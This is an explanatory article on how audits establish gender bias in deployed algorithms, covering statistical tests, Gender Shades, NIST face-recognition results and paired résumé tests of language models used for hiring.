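# How researchers and journalists establish that an algorithm in use is biased by gender

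## What it takes to show that a system in use is biased

Algorithmic gender bias occurs when an automated system systematically treats women and men differently and no legitimate difference between the two groups explains it. Automated systems rank job applicants, choose who sees an advert, select benefit claims for investigation and match faces to identities. More than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to earlier research cited in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

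Researchers, journalists and users have accused systems in all these fields of treating the sexes differently. Most of them worked from outside, with either a system's inputs and outputs or a file of past decisions. They could not see the code, the training data or the weights, which are the numbers that training sets inside a model. A test that uses only inputs and outputs is a black-box test. An audit is any planned test or analysis of a system's behaviour, whether outsiders run it alone or the operator cooperates.

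### Four claims in one accusation

Someone who calls a hiring algorithm biased against women is claiming that a disparity exists, that the system causes it, that no legitimate difference between women and men explains it, and that it harms somebody. These four claims need different evidence, and any of them can be true while another is false.

A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes or errors, whatever its cause and whether or not it is fair. Showing one requires counting the people the system assessed as well as those it selected. A shortlist of 30 women and 70 men is hard to interpret without knowing how many women and men applied. The numbers must also be large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

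To show that gender causes a disparity, researchers need to compare cases that differ only in gender. Records of real decisions rarely allow this comparison, because the women and men in them also differ in other ways, such as the jobs they apply for, their years of experience or the hours they spend online. Such a difference is a confounder if it could produce the same disparity without the system treating women and men differently. Experimenters avoid confounders with a paired test, in which they submit two inputs that are identical except for the signal of gender, such as a first name, and compare the results.

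To rule out a legitimate explanation for a gender gap, an auditor needs data on the relevant qualifications and an argument that they are relevant. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model's output may correlate with gender only because gender correlates with something relevant to the task, such as education. A simple comparison of averages would flag that model as unfair, but would pass a model that has equal averages and consistently ranks a woman below a man with identical relevant features. Auditors can avoid both errors by comparing women and men who are alike on those features, though much of the argument in real cases is about which features to include. If the auditor adjusts for career breaks, a system that penalises them will appear unbiased, even though the penalty may be how women are disadvantaged. Deciding whether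 an employer may fairly hold a break against an applicant requires evidence about the job as well as statistics.

A disparity counts as bias when it is systematic, can be traced to the system, and is not explained by a legitimate difference between the groups. Whether it caused harm is a separate question that depends on how people used the output.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained mathematical function that turns data about a person into a score or a label. A deployed system is the algorithm as used on real people, together with its settings, data and human operators. Evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

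In the hiring software of pymetrics, a company whose records Bommasani and colleagues obtained, several steps separate an applicant's performance in online games from the decision to interview them. The employer first influences the model by choosing at least 50 current employees whose play serves as the example of success. The model then converts each applicant's play into a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 is a recommendation. Some employers see only a yes or no, while others see three colours or five tiers. A recruiter then decides whom to interview.

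Each of these settings can create a disparity or remove one. Suppose a model scores 100 men and 100 women, and 40 of the men and 30 of the women score above 0.5, while 80 of the men and 76 of the women score above 0.3. With the same model, women pass at 75% of the men's rate if the cut-off is 0.5 and at 95% if it is 0.3. In the pymetrics records, 42 models were used for positions at more than one company, so a single model can be part of several deployed systems.

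The recruiters' role adds uncertainty because Bommasani and colleagues do not know how recruiters used the recommendations. They treat a "do not recommend" as close to a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many to read by hand. This inference is reasonable for high-volume hiring but weaker for a firm with a dozen candidates. They also note that earlier research on recruiters is mixed. In some studies, following the algorithm brought in less conventional candidates, but in another, people working with algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people working alone.

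### Kinds of harm, kinds of discrimination

Some systems allocate jobs, credit or benefits, or decide who sees adverts for well-paid posts. An unequal allocation harms identifiable people, at least in principle, and the evidence for it is who received what. Other systems portray people. An image search that returns only men for "engineer" repeats a stereotype to everyone who uses it, though it does not directly take a job from anyone.

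Harm through portrayal is harder to establish. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) discuss a group of women who in 2012 posted YouTube videos with their cleavage in the preview picture and labelled them as replies to popular videos. YouTube's recommendation algorithm was then presumably more likely to offer those videos to people who had just watched something topical. If that happened widely, the site would have been showing pictures of breasts to people interested in politics. No law forbade this, and many viewers may have been content. Sandvig and colleagues present it as a possible effect that nobody had measured, and add that one such recommendation proves nothing because it might appear for many reasons. Evidence of bias has to include a pattern across many users and some reason to think the pattern matters.

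Lawyers distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the US, means treating a person less favourably because of sex. Indirect discrimination, related to the US concept of disparate impact, is a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one sex without adequate justification. The law firm note Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude far more women than men and is lawful only if the business needs it. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces disparate impact doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Congress later wrote the doctrine into statute.

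The distinction affects what an investigator should look for. A paired test in which only the first name differs, and with it the sex the name signals, tests for direct discrimination. It would miss the lifting rule, which treats a woman and a man of equal strength alike. Outcome figures for all applicants would reveal the rule's effect but not whether the rule is justified. Courts have their own rules about who must prove which part.

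### Why deleting gender is not enough

Operators accused of bias often reply that their system is not given anyone's gender. Computer scientists call leaving gender out "fairness through unawareness", and Ferrara considers it naive because other data still encode the deleted attribute. Information that reveals gender in this way is called a proxy. A first name is a strong proxy, while a career break or softball listed as a hobby is a weaker one. But a model may combine dozens of features, and several weak proxies together can predict gender well.

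An algorithm can be biased by gender without anyone intending it. A firm might train a model to find applicants who resemble its best-rated staff, most of whom are men. Unbroken employment would be more common among those staff than among applicants in general, partly because fewer men take long parental leave. Training would therefore give unbroken employment a positive weight, whether or not it is related to good work. The model would then mark down more women than men, even though its data didn't include gender.

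Deleting gender also prevents auditors from checking for bias, because they can't compute how often women pass without knowing which applicants are women. In the pymetrics records, gender was missing for 52% of applicants.

Ferrara's thesis includes a test for this hidden kind of dependence. For each decision, the auditor calculates how much every feature contributed to the result, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently. The test can detect a model that favours women on one feature and penalises them on another, even when equal shares of women and men pass. But it requires enough access to calculate the contributions, which outsiders seldom have. A positive result also needs interpreting, because a feature such as lifting strength is closely related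 to sex but is a real requirement for some jobs.

### From paired testers to algorithm audits

Long before software, people could hide the reasons for their decisions. For example, a landlord who turned a family away could say that the flat was already taken. Head and Metaxa, in *AI Auditing*, trace the audit method to the 1940s, when activists visited housing providers to see whether they treated callers of different races equally. After US and British law banned racial discrimination in housing in the 1960s, teams of testers applied in person for homes, jobs and services. According to Sandvig and colleagues, economists working for the US federal housing department developed the formal audit study during the 1970s.

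Human testers always differ in more than sex or race, and those who expect discrimination may subtly provoke it. Correspondence tests avoid much of this difficulty by using postal applications. Researchers prepare equally good applications and assign the names at random, so any consistent difference in replies must come from the name. Head and Metaxa describe the best-known example, in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago and found that applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. This result shows the effect of names, which may suggest social class as well as race or sex. In a later email test, which Sandvig and colleagues cite, professors were less likely to answer a student they didn't know if the name suggested a woman or a member of a racial minority.

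In the early 2010s researchers began to apply the method to software. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that Google adverts suggesting an arrest record were 25% more likely to appear with Black-sounding names than with white-sounding ones. The move to software changed the purpose of an audit. Housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets a single named platform. Sandvig and colleagues therefore compare it to investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry, and they expect the companies to resist.

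They distinguish five designs. In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. US regulators required something similar for airline reservation systems in 1984, after American Airlines had ranked its own flights first, but internet companies guard their code as a trade secret. Even if researchers could read the code, it might not reveal discrimination, because a program is unlikely to contain a line that orders it to discriminate, and the harmful behaviour may arise only when the code runs on particular data.

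A noninvasive user audit gathers what ordinary users saw, through surveys or shared search histories. It needs a varied sample and, if it relies on memory, accurate recall. A scraping audit sends a platform repeated automated queries and records the results. Neither design assigns anything at random, so Sandvig and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell what caused any gap found this way.

A sock puppet audit is an experiment in which computer programs pose as users and the researchers decide which of them appear to be women. A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with paid workers or volunteers, who follow instructions about what to search for or whom to impersonate. Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourced audits were the most promising design, in large part because they feared that US computer-misuse law would treat scraping and fake accounts as unauthorised access. Researchers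 need many trials with any design, because a platform that personalises its output may never show two people the same page.

### Selection rates, ratios and luck

The most common measure of a disparity is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate (the share of the group that receives the favourable outcome) divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "adverse impact" only for a ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant, following guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

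They check significance with a two-proportion z-test. Let *s*ₘ and *s*𝓌 stand for the selection rates of men and women, *n*ₘ and *n*𝓌 for the numbers who applied, and *p* for the share selected among everyone together. Then

z = (*s*ₘ − *s*𝓌) / √[ *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*ₘ + 1/*n*𝓌) ]

The z statistic is the gap between men's and women's selection rates divided by the typical gap that luck would produce if both sexes were equally likely to be selected. The usual threshold is a z of 1.96 in either direction, which luck alone would reach about one time in twenty.

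Suppose a system selects 60 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.40, so the impact ratio is 0.75. The pooled share *p* is 140/400, or 0.35, so the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 × 0.01), about 0.048. Dividing the 0.10 gap between the rates by the standard error gives a z of about 2.1. If the system selected 15 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men, the rates and the ratio would stay the same, but the standard error would double and z would drop to about 1.05.

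| Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | z | How often luck alone gives so large a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.75 | 2.1 | about 4% of the time |
| 15 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.75 | 1.05 | about 29% of the time |
| 720 of 2,000 | 800 of 2,000 | 0.90 | 2.6 | about 1% of the time |

With 200 of each sex, an auditor can report adverse impact and say that luck is an unlikely explanation, though the data fit a true gap of anything from about 1 to 19 percentage points. With 50 of each sex, the ratio still falls below four-fifths, but the sample is too small for the auditor to report adverse impact or for the operator to claim there is none. The data fit anything from a true lead of 29 points for men to one of 9 points for women. Ferrara criticises comparing a bare ratio with a fixed threshold because it raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities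 in large ones. The sample of 2,000, for example, passes the four-fifths rule, yet the gap is very probably real.

Even the significant result does not show that the system treats women differently. Suppose the 400 applicants were applying for two jobs, one that accepts half of its applicants and one that accepts a tenth, regardless of sex. If 150 men and 100 women apply for the easier job, and 50 men and 100 women apply for the harder one, the totals accepted are exactly 80 men and 60 women. The whole disparity comes from the choice of job, which is a confounder.

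Pooling results across positions can also hide a disparity. Bommasani and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but recommends men and women at the same overall rate. They therefore tested each position separately. Across all positions together, every racial group's ratio was above 0.8, but 10.6% of individual positions had adverse impact on Black applicants. Very few positions met the standard for adverse impact on either women or men. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some statistically significant gaps by chance, so they applied a correction, without which the figure for Black applicants would have been 17.6%. They caution that adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not by itself show that an employer broke the law.

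The official standing of the four-fifths rule, which comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. The EEOC plans to rescind them, with a target date of January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), which stresses that the statute's own disparate impact provisions remain in force. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Whatever happens to the guidelines, researchers can still use the ratio as a measure, though the 0.8 threshold has always been a convention.

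### Equal selection or equal errors

Selection rates don't measure whether a system's predictions were correct. An auditor who knows the actual outcomes can compare error rates instead, but the two standards can conflict. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a training course that 30 of the women and 50 of the men would complete. A perfect predictor admits exactly those people, so it makes no errors but has an impact ratio of 0.6. To admit 40 of each sex, the course would have to accept 10 women who would drop out and reject 10 men who would finish. An imperfect predictor that does better than guessing and has equal error rates for both sexes will also admit a larger share of whichever sex completes the course more often. Which standard to use depends partly on why the outcomes differ. If fewer women finish because classes clash with their children's school hours, a system with equal error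 rates will carry that disadvantage into its admissions decisions.

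## Measuring error rates for women and men on commercial systems

An auditor who already knows the right answers can count a system's mistakes without seeing how it works. Many companies sell face analysis, face matching or speech transcription as an online service. Auditors can buy access, usually for a small fee, through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send a file and receive an answer. They first build a test set of files whose answers they know, with enough people in each group to compare. Then they send every file to the service, mark each answer right or wrong, and calculate the share of wrong answers for women, for men and for narrower groups such as darker-skinned women.

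Most of the work goes into the test set, because women's and men's files should be alike in everything besides gender that could make a file difficult. In speech recognition, the right answer is a transcript that people have typed and checked. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the service got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the transcript. If the women read prepared sentences into a good microphone while the men chatted over the phone, the men would get the higher error rate even if the service handled both kinds of voice equally well. Asking everyone to read the same passage on the same equipment removes these differences, but tests a kind of speech few customers send.

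### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru applied the design to gender classification, in which software labels a face as male or female without identifying the person. In April and May 2017 they tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the companies gave accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks in its documentation.

Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women: 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government collection, and 7.4% of those in Adience, a set made for gender classification. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations are towards one end or the other of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each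 person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. They judged each person's sex from names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance. The services were therefore scored against the sex that the researchers perceived, and the researchers, like the services, used only two categories. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set, or about 270 people.

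| Service | Error, all faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

"Gender Shades" describes its error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of faces given a label that were labelled wrongly. But the group figures for Microsoft and IBM combine to give the overall error rate only if each is the share of that group's faces that were labelled wrongly. The test set had about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's 20.8% error rate for them is consistent with a true rate of about 16% to 26%, and chance can't explain the gap between them and the other groups.

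A customer who saw only Microsoft's overall accuracy of 93.7% would have had little reason to worry. An overall figure is an average in which each group counts according to its size, so a large error in a small group hardly moves it. IJB-A consists of 4.4% darker-skinned women, 16.0% darker-skinned men, 20.2% lighter-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's service made the same errors on each group in that mix, its overall error would be

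0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% ≈ 2.2%

The company could then have advertised an accuracy of almost 98% for software that mislabelled one in five darker-skinned women. Separating the results by sex alone would have helped only a little, because Microsoft's error rate for all women, 10.7%, was well below its rate for darker-skinned women and well above its rate for lighter-skinned women.

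Picture quality could have confounded the comparison, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. There, Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. Picture quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap. However, the South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so few that an error-free result is still consistent with a true error rate of around 10%. The check also does not prove that dark skin itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the cause may be face shapes or ways of presenting gender that are correlated with skin colour and were rare in the training data.

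In one comparison in the South African results, men had the higher error rate. IBM's service mislabelled 1.6% of lighter-skinned men and no lighter-skinned women, but that 1.6% was only one portrait out of 64.

### What happened after the companies were named

The three companies received the results in December 2017, with no company named, and the public learned their names the following February. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the lowest and highest error rates shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++. IBM's gap halved but was still 16.7 points.

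The repeat audit added two companies that Gender Shades had not named. Amazon's service, Rekognition, mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%, while neither made a mistake on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini consider the contrast with the companies Gender Shades had named a sign that public naming pushes companies to act. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which supports this view. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence because nobody had run the test on their services in 2017, so they may have improved as well. Some of the progress may also have been specific to these 1,270 faces. The researchers had not given the companies the test set, but the paper described it well enough for a company to rebuild it.

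Amazon disputed the findings. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, objected that the researchers had tested the wrong task. Gender classification is facial analysis, whereas police use facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity and relies on different technology and training data. In *Note to Press* (2019), ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, accused journalists of confusing the two. Buolamwini replied that a company with one biased face product should check all the others, according to WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*. In an open letter described by DevClass, other researchers added that the study had never claimed to measure recognition accuracy. Amazon was right that a 31% error rate in labelling gender is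 not a 31% risk of a false match, but it was still the error rate of a product that Amazon sold.

Wood's second objection was that the researchers had not stated which confidence threshold they used. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Amazon advised police to rely only on matches that scored at least 99%. The audits applied no threshold and counted whichever label had the higher score. The choice of threshold can greatly change the measured error rate. When IBM reran the Gender Shades test on its own updated service, it counted only answers with a confidence above 99% and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

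Both figures can be correct, because a strict confidence threshold removes doubtful answers and so leaves some people unclassified. In Gender Shades, IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker-skinned women, so such a threshold would have left them unclassified most often. An audit that applies a threshold needs to report how many women and men the service failed to classify, as well as the errors among the rest.

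Amazon also said that the researchers had used an outdated version, and it described its own test on more than 12,000 pictures, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. The company found no significant difference in accuracy across the groups. But Amazon gave no error rates and sorted people by ethnicity instead of skin type, so its results cannot be compared directly with the audit's.

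### Labels that have no right answer

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell tools that detect nudity or rate how sexually suggestive, or "racy", a picture is, and platforms can use these ratings to limit who sees the picture. Two journalists ran hundreds of photographs of women and men through these tools for The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023). Microsoft's tool scored a picture of two women in underwear 96% for raciness and a picture of two men in underwear 14%. Google's tool gave its highest raciness score to a National Cancer Institute photograph of a clinical breast examination, and Amazon's tool labelled the same photograph explicit nudity.

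Most people would call the result for the medical photograph a mistake, but there is no such agreement about the underwear pictures because raciness has no single uncontested definition, as the researcher Abeba Birhane told the newspaper. The journalists could therefore measure a disparity in scores but not an error rate. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, replied that initial results did not suggest more false positives for women than for men. Her claim has the same weakness, because someone must first decide which positives are false. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell thought that straight men had probably labelled the training pictures, which would build their judgement into the software, but she had no labelling records to support this.

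An auditor could get closer to an answer by asking women and men in several countries to rate the same pictures and reporting how far the software departs from each group's ratings. The auditor could also test the software against a platform's written rules, which at least define what the platform considers unacceptable. The Guardian's journalists chose their pictures themselves, so a reader who thinks the women's poses were more suggestive than the men's can dismiss the comparison.

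One of their experiments avoids this objection. Microsoft's tool gave Gianluca Mauro, a co-author of the article, a raciness score below 22% when he posed bare-chested in long trousers. His score rose to 97% when he put on a bra and 99% when the bra hung beside him. The tool was apparently reacting to the bra, a proxy for gender. The journalists also posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, where the picture of women got eight views in an hour and the picture of men got 655. This suggests that raciness scores affect how many people see a post, but one pair of posts isn't enough to rule out other causes. LinkedIn told the newspaper that it used automated techniques, expert review and reports from members to find content that broke its rules.

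### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software reports a match. A false positive is a reported match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a missed match between two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives.

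The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers send to it. These algorithms score how similar two faces are, and a system declares a match if the score reaches a set threshold. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a system normally applies the same threshold to everyone because it cannot adjust to the person in the picture. Error rates can still differ between groups. If an algorithm tends to give pairs of different women higher scores than pairs of different men, false matches will be more common among women.

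To compare false match rates for women and men, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match overall, according to its *FRTE Demographics*. It compares only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, since even poor software can tell a young man from an old woman. For each of 25 combinations of age group and region, NIST divides the women's false match rate by the men's, then takes the geometric mean of the 25 ratios. A result of 1 means that women and men have equal rates. Differences in age or origin between the women and men in the photographs can't easily distort the result, because each ratio compares women and men from the same age group and region.

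In 2019 NIST found more false positives among women than men, consistently across algorithms and sets of photographs, though race had a larger effect. Explore AI Ethics (2019) reproduces the finding. Algorithms have become much more accurate since then, but Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between demographic groups remained in the September 2026 results.

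British tests show how much error rates depend on the algorithm. In December 2025, the Home Office's *Summary* presented an independent evaluation of the Cognitec software that police used to search the Police National Database. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the National Physical Laboratory had found that the software misidentified women, and Black and Asian people, at significantly higher rates than white men. Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports that at a lower setting, 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the database returned at least one wrong person, compared with 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

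AI Incident Database's *UK Facial Recognition System Reportedly Exhibits Higher False Positive Rates* notes that Black women fared especially badly. CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software, cites a false positive rate of 9.9% for them in its article *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026). If that figure comes from the same test, and the test had about as many Black men as Black women, the men's rate was only about 1%. The gap between Black women and Black men would then be larger than the gap between Asian and white people.

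The laboratory found no significant demographic variation in an Idemia algorithm that the Home Office intends to use in a new national service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, over a range of thresholds, the algorithm found every person it should have found and produced no false positives for any group. The result is encouraging, but its strength depends on the number of searches. If 1,000 searches for a group produced no errors, that would still be consistent with a true false positive rate of up to 0.3%.

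Women get more false positives, but the same software could disadvantage men in another use. If it gives women higher similarity scores than men in every comparison, including between two photographs of the same person, a single threshold will miss more correct matches for men. At an automatic door, more men would then have to try again or find a member of staff. In a police search, however, a miss may benefit the man the software fails to find.

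Auditors can express a gap as a ratio or as a difference, and the two can rank services differently. A service that fails on 0.2% of women and 0.1% of men has twice the error rate for women, but this amounts to one extra failure per thousand women. A service that fails on 12% of women and 8% of men has only one and a half times the error rate for women, but this amounts to 40 extra failures per thousand. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the company Fime and academic partners, who concluded that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition systems. A report that gives both error rates, not only their ratio, lets readers judge the gap for themselves.

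### The customer's images, settings and staff

Laboratories and outside auditors test software on pictures they chose, while customers use it on their own. NIST warns that poor photography alone can create a gap between groups, for example when nobody adjusts a camera for very tall or very short people and it records their faces at an angle. Women are shorter on average, so an entrance camera at the wrong height could miss more women even if the algorithm performs equally well on good portraits of both sexes.

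The mix of faces in the database being searched also affects the false positive rate. NIST's search test uses a database with 94,115 women and 61,147 men from East Asia. An East Asian woman who isn't in it could therefore be wrongly matched to about one and a half times as many people of her own sex as an East Asian man who isn't in it. In a mostly male database, the imbalance would favour women. NIST therefore cautions that its false positive rates for searches do not carry over to other databases.

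Customers also choose the settings. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) says that the British software was more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people "on some settings". Wilding and Boffey report that police forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one. Earlier, in the US, Amazon had advised a 99% confidence threshold, but Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quotes a sheriff's office that said it neither set nor used one. NIST's Grother says the continued use of old algorithms is another risk, so a good result for a company's newest version may not apply to the one a customer still runs.

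A person often decides what to do about a match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US that involved a false match, as of March 2026. In one of these cases, police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking. Officers could have ruled her out by watching surveillance footage, which showed that the suspect was not pregnant. To find out whether such failures happen more often to women or to men, an auditor would need the police's search logs and a record of what officers did with each match.

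## Changing only the gender in otherwise identical inputs

To count a system's errors, testers need to know the right answers, and in hiring they rarely do. They can't look up which of 200 applicants deserved an interview. A paired test avoids this problem by comparing the system's answers to inputs that differ only in gender. If the system recommends a résumé under the name Laurie and rejects the same résumé under the name Neil, the applicant's qualifications can't explain the difference.

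Much of the recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text in reply to a written request called a prompt. An employer can give an LLM a job description and a résumé and ask for a score or recommendation. Researchers have tested dozens of models this way and disagree about which sex the models favour.

### Why a matched pair supports a causal claim

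Gender caused a rejection if the same applicant would have succeeded as a member of the other sex. Nobody can observe both outcomes with a human employer, because a recruiter who receives the same application twice under different names will notice. Correspondence tests therefore use similar applications and compare averages. A language model has no record of earlier queries unless someone supplies it, so a tester can submit the same résumé first as a woman's and then as a man's.

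For each pair, *y*ₘ is 1 if the system recommends the man's version and 0 if it does not, and *y*𝓌 is defined the same way for the woman's version. The estimated effect of the gender signal is the average of *y*ₘ − *y*𝓌 over all the pairs.

Because a first name can signal more than gender, testers use many names and choose them to be alike in everything else they signal. Scores can also vary by chance, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, describes tests of two recruitment platforms that gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Someone who submitted only one pair of CVs could easily mistake this variation for an effect of gender. Testers can submit many pairs, turn the randomness off, or send the same CV several times to see how much its score varies.

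As with the rule about lifting 100 pounds, the test will miss a penalty for career breaks if both versions contain the same break.

### One pair of résumés, from construction to estimate

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) began with 6,007 adverts for entry-level jobs in the US. For each advert they built a fictitious candidate with a school, a degree, a grade average and a work history suited to the area and industry. They put a man's name on one copy of this profile and a woman's name on the other. To keep the signal of race the same, they took both names from lists of distinctively Black names or both from lists of distinctively White names.

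The researchers prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. They submitted each copy separately, so the model never compared the man and the woman directly, and they set the randomness to zero. They built four pairs for each advert with each set of names. After dropping incomplete adverts, they had 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models.

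Most pairs got the same answer twice and contribute nothing to the gap. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the man got a yes, *c* the number in which only the woman did, and *n* the number of all pairs. The gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, it is

(1,750 − 827) / 48,048 ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points in favour of men.

To check whether luck could produce such a gap, the researchers used McNemar's test. If the gender of the name made no difference, pairs with different answers should split about evenly between men and women. The test statistic is

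χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

and luck alone pushes it above 3.84 about one time in twenty. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is about 330. Pairs that share an advert are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also recalculated the uncertainty with each advert as a unit. Their conclusions did not change.

| Model | Release | Yes for the man only | Yes for the woman only | Gap in percentage points |
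|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 1,750 | 827 | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 1,137 | 3,926 | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 597 | 1,484 | 1.85 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 1,873 | 1,886 | 0.03 for women, not significant |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1,991 | 3,008 | 2.12 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 1,738 | 1,684 | 0.11 for men, not significant |
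| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1,208 | 1,531 | 0.67 for women |

The other six models favoured women by 0.18 to 0.84 points. The smallest of these gaps, for Gemma-4-31B, is no longer significant after a correction for testing thirteen models.

How much a gap matters depends on how many candidates the model approves. Claude 3 Haiku approved only about 25% of them. With a gap of 5.8 percentage points, it approved roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.79 and counts as adverse impact on them. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91%, so women's impact ratio was about 0.98, even though the model rejected women about a quarter more often than men.

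Changing the names still changed some answers from the two models without a significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 3,422 pairs, or 7% of the total, but the differences went in each direction almost equally often. Some of these differences may come from particular names, and some from technical instability that remains even with the randomness off. The model could also favour men for some jobs and women for others, but Gao and colleagues do not break their results down by occupation.

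In their tables, GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of candidates in the test for race and 45% in the test for gender, though the prompt and the type of profile were the same. Something besides the names seems to have changed between the two runs. This would not create a gender gap within one run, but it suggests that details of the set-up can change a model's answers far more than gender does.

### Results that point in opposite directions

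Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, put different names on résumés and compared how they ranked for nine occupations. They tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A search tool can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests, women's names in 11.1%, and neither in 37%, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*.

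These percentages are shares of 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. Men's names led in 14 tests (52%), women's in three, and neither in ten. The 52% is not the share of individual comparisons that men won, and the percentages do not measure the size of the advantage.

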